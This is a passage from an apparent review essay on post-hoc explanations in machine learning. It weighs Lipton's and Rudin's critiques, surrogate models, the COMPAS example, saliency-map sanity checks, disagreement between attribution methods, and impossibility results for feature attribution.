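Lipton compares post-hoc explanations to those given in hiring and college admissions, where attributing decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguises discrimination by race or gender. An admissions officer who rejects an applicant for lack of leadership may be lying or may sincerely believe it. The rejection letter is the same either way, and the applicant cannot learn from it that the college admitted people of another race with similar records. Discovering that requires comparing many decisions. Lipton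 cites only a 2014 newspaper opinion article about Harvard and Asian American applicants, so the analogy illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true almost by definition, but "need not" is weaker than "does not". For example, a comparison of two neighbouring leaves in a large decision tree is post-hoc but exactly right.

The second premise fits some methods better than others. Ehsan and colleagues' Frogger network learned from remarks by human players, so its training rewarded sentences that sounded human. Saliency maps and LIME scores come from fixed procedures that don't depend on readers' approval, but researchers can still select appealing explanations when they choose which results to publish. Rudin complains that papers usually show a saliency map only for the correct label. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for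 "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, so a reader who saw only the husky map would think too well of the method.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a 2026 study of fake-review detection, found that explanations faithful to the model may seem opaque or arbitrary to people. Explanations shaped by how people usually explain things seemed more useful and persuasive, but they risked having little connection with what the model did.

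An explanation chosen for its plausibility can also be faithful. If a classifier recognizes huskies by their ears and fur, the faithful explanation is also convincing. Plausibility and faithfulness are more likely to diverge when the model has a fault, which is also when users most need a faithful explanation. If the classifier relies on snow, the faithful explanation looks strange, and a developer who prefers convincing explanations may discard it.

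The third premise does not hold for people with access to the model, who can do more than read an explanation. They can check a counterfactual by rerunning the model. Most patients, defendants and borrowers have no such access, so the premise usually holds for them.

The argument is sound, and its conclusion is modest. It establishes that post-hoc explanations can mislead, but not how often they do.

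### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin makes the stronger claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. So an explanation that people use alongside a black box must be inaccurate somewhere.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. The argument largely works for explanations of that kind. If a five-question tree matched a neural network on every possible input, a hospital could use the tree and discard the network. So if a black box is worth keeping, a much simpler surrogate will usually give different outputs for some inputs.

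But many explanations don't try to replicate the model. "The model would approve this loan if the applicant earned $2,000 more" is a claim about the model's output for two inputs, and it can be completely true without describing the rest of the model's behaviour. An explanation can answer one question faithfully and leave others unanswered, but Rudin treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one.

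Rudin also argues that an explanation can be correct and still omit too much to be useful, and this criticism is harder to answer. A saliency map may correctly identify the pixels that affect a score without showing what the network does with them. A borrower may learn from a counterfactual that cutting debt by $5,000 and increasing savings by half would get the loan approved, when finding a job that pays $500 more a week would have been easier. The lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for that borrower.

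*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. These results favour Rudin's position, but they mainly concern the worst case. Finding the best interpretable model is also very hard in the worst case, yet CORELS found it for the Florida data.

### What 90% agreement means

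Rudin next considers a surrogate that agrees with a black box 90% of the time. Its explanations are wrong the other 10% of the time, so Rudin argues that people cannot trust them and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

A surrogate model with 90% fidelity can be worthless as an explanation. Suppose a lender's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the model on the other 900, so its fidelity is 90%, but it is wrong about every applicant who wants to know why the lender refused them.

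However, the lender can run both models on each applicant and withhold the explanation when they disagree. The cases where they agree are more troublesome, because the surrogate may reach the same output for a different reason. The share of faithful explanations could therefore be far below 90%.

The last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, does not follow. A hospital that discards a bad explanation still has its other evidence, such as the model's record on new patients. That evidence may be inadequate, as a good test score was in the asthma case, but the bad explanation does not weaken it.

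### COMPAS and the surrogate that used race

Rudin gives an example of a surrogate that gets the right output for the wrong reason. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could predict such a model's outputs fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". This rule would describe the pattern of outputs but not how the model calculates them.

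Rudin believes that something similar happened with COMPAS, the commercial risk score. The news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias in a 2016 analysis. By Rudin's account, its journalists fitted a linear model that included race, age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

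An invented example shows why non-linearity matters. Suppose a risk score is 9 for anyone under 25 and 3 for everyone else. In the records, half the people in group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. The best-fitting linear model is

score = 3 − 0.3 × (age − 30) + 3 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

| Group | Age | Real score | Linear model | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
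| A | 20 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| A | 40 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| A | 30 | 3 | 6 | No |

The linear model includes age and matches every record, but it adds three points for belonging to group A, even though the real score does not use group membership. A straight line cannot reproduce the sudden drop at age 25, so the fit compensates by using group membership.

A surrogate that uses race is therefore poor evidence that the original model does. This does not prove that COMPAS ignores race, since its formula is secret. It also does not settle whether COMPAS is fair, because a score that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one racial group than another. Researchers can check for that by counting the mistakes, without a surrogate.

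Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That seems sensible, because a judge who reads about a trend is less likely to mistake it for the model's reason. For COMPAS, publishing the model might have been a better solution. According to Rudin, the documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if its owner revealed it.

### Reliable nearby, misleading further away

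Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified explanations to scientific models. Engineers know that Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. The paper argues that most explanation methods produce results that are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading", and the people who receive them may not know where they stop being reliable.

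They illustrate the problem with someone who believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told that it has three wings, the person will probably assume that it lost one. If told that it has two, the person may decide it is a fly. To accept that it is a spider, the person would want to hear both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. A linear explanation must give wings a single weight, which cannot be right for both losing one wing and losing two. It also cannot express that the legs and wings matter in combination.

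Developers therefore have to balance the simplicity of an explanation, the size of the region it covers and its accuracy there. For an applicant who earns $40,000, LIME might correctly show that more income raises the score. But if the score stops rising with income at $50,000, an applicant who took this for a general rule could work a second job to earn more than that without improving the score any further.

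Mittelstadt and colleagues think experts can use approximations well if they know where the approximations fail, but they wrote in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing those limits. This criticism is more useful in practice than the claim that explanations must be wrong, because developers can respond by testing and reporting an explanation's limits.

### The case for useful approximations

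Defenders of post-hoc explanation accept that it simplifies but deny that this makes it worthless. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that people can understand something through a representation that is partly false. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, which makes the network easier to understand as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. A surrogate model might likewise be "true enough" for a particular purpose, a phrase Páez takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Páez adds that the surrogate must be as faithful as possible and that its limitations must be fully disclosed.

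This is a good answer to the claim that a single inaccuracy makes an explanation useless. But a mapmaker knows the real network and chooses what to distort, while someone who fits a surrogate to a black box may not know where the surrogate is wrong. A passenger who arrives at the wrong station soon notices, but a rejected borrower may never learn that an explanation was wrong. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that scientific toy models also differ from surrogates because they usually represent something in the world rather than another model.

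*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that doctors can benefit from "functional understanding", such as knowing how a system's outputs are likely to change when its inputs change, without knowing how the system reasons. It cites one study in which explanations improved people's predictions of a system's outputs, and another in which radiologists were more accurate with heat maps. It also argues that there is no reason to hold machines to a higher standard than human experts, whom people rely on even though their stated reasons often differ from the process behind their judgments.

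Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez in support, but Páez thinks functional understanding falls well short of what people need. In Páez's view, changing a few inputs and watching the outputs gives someone little basis for predicting what will happen in new conditions, because such predictions require some knowledge of how the model works. Relying on functional understanding alone would mean trusting the black box like an oracle.

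The comparison with human experts is partly fair, since a rule that accepted only complete accounts of mechanism would exclude most human advice. But Lipton modelled his warning on the explanations given by admissions officers, who are also human experts. Hatherley and colleagues give a similar example themselves. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when the real reason is concern about the manager's own role. Lack of money would be a good reason, but if an employee then found the money, the manager would still reject the proposal. A borrower who acts on an unfaithful explanation could waste effort in the same way.

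Hatherley and colleagues say post-hoc explanations are no "silver bullet", and that hospitals also need to train users and monitor systems after adopting them. This is compatible with Lipton's warning against accepting explanations blindly.

Oh defends post-hoc methods as tools for scientific discovery. Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue. Explanations of the networks led them to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the cell clusters that contain insulin-producing cells. They found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes. Their statistical models accounted for age, sex and body mass index.

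This is a good use of post-hoc explanation, but the evidence for the finding comes from the tissue measurements, which would have given the same distances even if the explanations had been unfaithful to the networks. A scientist can follow up a doubtful explanation with a separate study, which a patient or borrower usually cannot do.

Oh also answers Rudin by arguing that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts one should be willing to accept an explanation that simplifies a model. The parallel is weaker when a model makes decisions about people. The Florida rule list may simplify the causes of crime, but if a court used it, the defendant could read the exact rules that produced the prediction. With a black box and a surrogate, the defendant could read only the surrogate, which did not produce the prediction. Oh acknowledges that the defence relies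 mainly on one case study and gives no way to measure how accurate an explanation has to be.

### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable model may not describe how the world works, though scientists often assume it does. Reliability means that the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its predictions the way nature produces the outcomes.

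They support this with three cases, the first of which is real. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between images changed the outputs far more than swapping random patches did, so the maps were faithful. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as the lungs, so a reader needed knowledge of X-rays to recognize that only the lungs were relevant to the disease.

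In the second case, sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital researchers can reach. A model could diagnose position instead of disease and pass every test. To detect this, researchers would need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, which ordinary records would not contain. In the third case, a model is right about every possible input but calculates its answers by a process unlike the natural one, so a faithful explanation of the model would describe the wrong process.

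Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists must then support with other evidence, as Klein and colleagues did. Oh and Jin also consider models restricted in advance to fit known causes. An explanation of such a model may describe the real structure, but only because the modeller assumed that structure.

The same reasoning applies to models that people can read directly. Readers can see how such a model makes its predictions, but the model may still misrepresent the world. The additive pneumonia model gave asthma patients a lower risk, and a reader who concluded that asthma lowers the risk would have been badly wrong.

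### Interpretable models and accuracy

Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. One objection is that this would make predictions less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, though the strength of the evidence varies with the kind of data.

The evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data. In an earlier project on New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.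 The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and retraining, and its most accurate models were sparse. The additive pneumonia model also did slightly better than a random forest.

Simple models can have practical advantages that a test score does not capture. COMPAS needs 130 or more entries per form. If clerks had an independent 1% chance of getting each entry wrong, at least 73% of the forms would contain an error, compared with about 3% for the Florida rule list, which needs three entries.

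Even for medical records, some evidence contradicts Rudin's claim. The first pneumonia researchers gave up some accuracy by rejecting their neural network, and Lipton and colleagues' linear models needed heavily engineered features to come close to neural networks. The claim also assumes that good features are already available, and preparing them can take a lot of expert work. Many of the favourable examples come from Rudin's own projects, so they show that accurate interpretable models are possible but not how common they are.

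Rudin offers a theoretical reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist. If a dataset allows many different models of similar accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. This is plausible for noisy data such as records of reoffending, where complicated models have little extra to learn. But it is a conjecture, since a large set of accurate models could consist entirely of complicated ones.

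For images, Rudin describes a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might find that a bird's head resembles the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow and that its throat resembles a typical throat. The score for each species is

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the similarity to one stored part, and each w is its weight. These similarities determine the prediction, and such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. However, a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a user can see that the model matched two heads but not whether it matched them by shape, colour or background. In Lipton's terms, the final step is decomposable but the earlier ones are not.

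Language is harder still, because nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a letter or answer open-ended questions. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) made part of a language model readable by giving each word several fixed lists of numbers, which tended to capture different aspects of its meaning. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these lists, so people can see what each one contributes, but a conventional network still calculates the weights. The model needed 170 million parameters to match an ordinary model with 124 million.

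Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set most of the weights in small language models to zero. They could then trace how a model did simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching mark. At a given size, sparser models were easier to trace but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than leading language models have. Both projects suggest that making language models interpretable also makes them less capable, at least with these designs.

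Lipton warns that insisting on transparency could mean giving up predictive power merely because institutions distrust new methods. A hospital that wins doctors' trust with a simpler model might provide worse care in the long run. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It would be easier to defend because it does not take a side in the dispute. If a hospital learned that a readable model would miss three more cases of pneumonia in every 1,000 patients, it could weigh those missed cases against the chance of finding another error like the one about asthma.

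## Tests of whether explanations track the model

Researchers have tested when post-hoc explanations mislead by scrambling models, planting faults in them, and comparing the explanations that different methods give for the same prediction. Others have proved limits on what anyone can learn from an explanation. Most of the experiments are several years old, but the methods tested are still in use.

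### Scrambling the network

An edge detector is a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that its output can look much like a saliency map. The outlines often fall on the object that a network has recognized, so a viewer might accept them as an explanation, although the edge detector uses no network.

To find out which saliency methods had the same defect, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and made a new map at each stage. If the maps hardly change, they cannot be showing what the network learned.

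In another test, they randomly shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its maps resemble those of the network trained on the correct labels, the maps do not explain how the images relate to the labels.

The researchers ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and both tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

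| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses derivatives at a late layer to make a coarse map | Passed |
| Guided BackProp | Works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps | Failed |
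| Gradient × input | Multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the derivatives between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Mixed |

Guided BackProp's maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They changed visibly when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer.

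The mixed results came from the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. Randomizing the top layers was enough to scramble the signs, but the maps still looked much the same. A made-up image of four pixels, two of them black, shows why.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Derivative, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
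| Derivative, random network | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 0 | 0 | 24 | −18 |
| Gradient × input, random network | 0 | 0 | −16 | 9 |

A map that ignores signs highlights pixels 3 and 4 for both networks, because black pixels have a value of zero and multiplying by zero always leaves them dark. The map therefore shows the object's shape regardless of what the network has learned.

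Integrated Gradients passes or fails depending on whether the comparison includes the signs of its attributions. Sarpong and Commey, citing the 2018 study, list it as an unqualified pass on both tests, which oversimplifies the result. They make no claim in their table about LIME or Kernel SHAP on either test.

### Criticism of the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. Even an untrained network responds mainly to its strokes, so trained and untrained networks may produce similar maps that are both reasonable.

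Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps of trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps of untrained networks highlighted both halves. Both Guided BackProp and the plain gradient showed this difference, so both passed. Yona and Greenfeld still agreed that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they worried that this requirement might be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. However, they supported their case with example maps that readers have to compare by eye, and the 2018 study had warned against relying on such comparisons.

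Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noisy maps score well on the test. A map of random dots that changes every time resembles no other map, so it scores very well. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

Binder and colleagues also objected to randomizing a network from the top down. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in a photograph, no weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers change. In one network with shortcuts between its layers, even the output scores stayed correlated after the researchers randomized a layer, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

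This objection is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change when only some layers are random. It does not explain why Guided BackProp's maps stayed similar when every layer was randomized. But Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured how the output changed. Guided BackProp did substantially better on that test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The two kinds of test therefore favour different methods, and neither can show which method is more faithful.

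Researchers still use randomization tests, often alongside other tests. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the shuffled-label test and suggests extending it beyond feature attributions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses weight randomization only as a complementary check. In its tests, randomizing the last three layers left one method's maps almost unchanged.

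Whether a map passes or fails can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map had a similarity of 0.963 to its randomized version on a common scale where 1 is the maximum, but the brightest tenth of the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about as much as chance would produce. Integrated Gradients did fairly well in *GNN-VIEW* (2026) on a model of the Earth's weather and climate systems, although earlier researchers had rated it poorly.

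An explanation method's failure on a randomization test is most informative when the researcher has randomized the whole network and knows that the right map should have changed. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method that produced random dots would also pass.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, many of the students already suspected that the classifier relied on snow before seeing any explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would also reveal a cue that the user did not suspect.

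The researchers planted cues linked to particular classes in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They then trained models on the altered images and tested them by adding the cues to other images. A model counted as faulty if adding the cue switched its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

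The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, TCAV and influence functions. The saliency maps included SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, and influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

When an image contained the tag, saliency maps of the faulty models highlighted it, but maps of the normal models often did too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the plain gradient.

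| Images | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For dogs, the maps matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted on a map could not safely conclude that the model was using it. Blurred backgrounds caused the opposite problem, because saliency maps and TCAV both revealed them poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

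To imitate a user who does not know about the tag, the researchers also made maps for images without one. They compared the maps of faulty and normal models and concluded that the methods would not alert a user, but the scores do not clearly support this. For hand X-rays, three of the four saliency methods had similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the faulty model's maps did look different. Still, a developer with only the faulty model would have no normal maps to compare them with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

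The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
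|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations seem to have made people more cautious. Among people who were not warned, the median rating for the faulty model was 3 with any type of explanation and 4 without one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the faulty model. Someone has to choose the right concept for TCAV to test, so it is more useful for confirming a suspected problem than for discovering one.

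*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare every type of explanation on its ability to detect unknown cues and argued, more hopefully, that some may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues had tested only image models, and they cited research on text in which success varied with the task and the cue. Their results support the narrow conclusion that an explanation works best as a check on a visible cue that someone already has in mind.

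### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan decision in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another.

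Nearly all of them said the scores were not comparable, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. For example, if two explanations share three of their top five features, their "feature agreement" is 0.6. "Rank agreement" is stricter and counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists.

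They used these measures to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on several models:

- On records of defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders when explaining a neural network.
- On news articles, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words held the same position for most pairs of methods.
- On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically no agreement.

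Disagreement does not prove that any explanation is unfaithful. On the defendants' records, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed, which makes sense because they measure different things. In the two-pixel example, where the score is x₁² + 3x₂ with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 100, both calculations are correct, but the gradient ranks the first pixel higher, by 8 to 3, while gradient × input ranks the second higher, by 300 to 32.

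The larger worry is how people choose between explanations that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to another group of 25 people from academia and industry. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were about which explanation better fitted their intuition. People who choose by intuition are selecting for plausibility, as Lipton warned, even if the methods themselves do not.

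The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. That is 12 of only 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work and described what they did. The other two mentioned measures such as fidelity. The interviews and comparisons of methods are better evidence that disagreements are common than this figure is of how people handle them.

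*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, but took no position on whether the explanations would be correct. That caution seems right, because methods can agree for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, Guided BackProp produces pictures very similar to those of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

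### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Perhaps a cleverer reader could still extract the truth from a SHAP score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some common questions no reader can be sure of doing better than a guess. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image.
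- Linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be varied enough to include models that behave, near the input, in either of the ways the reader is trying to tell apart, and that can vary as needed further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models do not. The baseline must also include values outside the range the reader is asking about.

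An invented lender whose model uses one feature, income, illustrates the theorem. The applicant earns $40,000 and the baseline is an income of zero. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at $40,000 minus the score at zero. The four possible models below follow straight lines between the incomes shown.

| Model | Score at $0 | Score at $30,000 | Score at $40,000 | Score at $45,000 | Attribution for income |
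|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 0 |

The applicant wants to know whether earning another $5,000 would raise the score. It would raise the score under model A, lower it under B and make no difference under C, but income has an attribution of 40 in all three. Under D, the extra income would raise the score by the same amount as under A, but income has an attribution of zero.

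Now suppose the applicant has to choose between "the score rises" and "the score falls" after seeing an attribution of 40. If the applicant says "rises" with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B. The two always add up to 1. In general, the theorem states that

chance of being right when the score rises + chance of being right when it falls ≤ 1

where each chance refers to the model on which the reader does worst. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always saying "rises" gives 1 + 0, so nobody can guarantee a better result from the attribution alone.

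Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that interpreted a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result. Model D shows that a feature with zero attribution can still affect the result.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like B or D, so it does not imply that such inferences are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to infer whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output responded much to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests concerned individual pixels, which users rarely care about, so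 the tabular results are more relevant to practice.

The theorem leaves several uses of these methods open. The gradient reliably describes the effect of very small changes, and in the example it would correctly give slopes of 1, −1, 0 and 1, but it can mislead readers about larger changes. Attributions also work if the reader knows that the model is linear. An attribution of 40 over $40,000 of income can then only mean one point for every $1,000. SHAP can also still serve as an agreed convention for dividing credit, since that use does not involve predicting what the model will do.

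Someone with access to the model can also test it directly instead of relying on an attribution. The lender could rerun model B with an income of $45,000 and see the score fall. Harder questions need more runs, but Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 would be enough to determine, with over 90% reliability, whether small changes to a group of ten features affect the output by more than 1%. This assumes a known limit on how quickly the output can change.

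### Explanations that rule something out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation tells the reader anything new about a model. They consider a broader range of methods than the impossibility theorem does, and their definition works by elimination:

1. Start with every model that the reader considers possible.
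2. Keep only those that give the observed output for the input in question.
3. Keep only those that would also receive the same explanation.

If step 3 removes no models, the explanation is trivial. An explanation that only repeats the prediction, for example, is perfectly faithful but trivial. To be informative, an explanation has to leave a less complex set of models than the set after step 2, so removing a few odd models is not enough.

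Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels. This quantity is called Rademacher complexity:

R = average of [ the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for any model f in the set ]

Each σ is a random label, +1 or −1, for one of n randomly drawn inputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the set can match any labels, R is 1. If the set contains only one model, R is 0 because that model cannot adapt to the labels.

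Background knowledge makes a large difference. Suppose a model's output at x = 2 is 5, and a gradient explanation gives its slope there as 3. If the reader knows that the model is a straight line, it must be 3x − 1, and its output at x = 10 must be 29. But if the line may have tiny, steep ripples, the model could also be

f(x) = x + 3 + 0.01 × sin(200(x − 2))

This function also has an output of 5 and a slope of 3 at x = 2, but its output at x = 10 is only about 13, because the slope at x = 2 comes mostly from a ripple too small to see on a graph. The explanation was accurate in both cases, but it was informative only to a reader who could rule out such ripples.

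Günther and colleagues proved similar results for several methods. One of them, the anchor, explains a decision by giving a rule, such as "income above $40,000 and no missed payments", and the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
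| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Ordinary counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients because SHAP uses the model's outputs over much of the input space. But the scores for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can produce the same scores for that applicant and still give almost any outputs to other people.

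Some explanations are informative even for complex models because they describe a whole region of inputs. If an anchor has no exceptions, everyone who matches its rule gets the same decision. If a counterfactual is provably the nearest one, no smaller change would alter the decision. In practice, programs usually search only for a close counterfactual, so a smaller change might also alter the decision.

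The definition is stricter than some users need. If a lender truthfully tells an applicant that another $2,000 of income would have secured the loan, the applicant has learned something useful, even though the counterfactual is not informative by this definition. But the applicant cannot infer that another $3,000 would also have been enough. Günther and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that explanations are hard to judge in isolation, since the methods examine the model's behaviour at other inputs. Judging methods this way is reasonable for auditors, who need to know how a model treats many people, but less so for a single borrower.

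They suggest that developers disclose a limit on the model's complexity or show that an explanation stays stable throughout a region around the input. Without such additions, they doubt that current methods are suitable for the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. An outsider would also need a way to check the developer's claims.

This partly supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, because an explanation may be of little use unless the model is restricted in some way. But the restriction does not have to make the model readable. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose slopes change only gradually, and nobody could work through those by hand. They have not shown how strict the restriction must be for an explanation to be useful in practice.

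### Where the failures come from

Some explanations fail because the method depends little on the model. An edge detector does not use the model at all, and Guided BackProp came close to this on the original image tasks. Randomizing the model's weights can expose the problem if the researcher knows that the saliency map should change.

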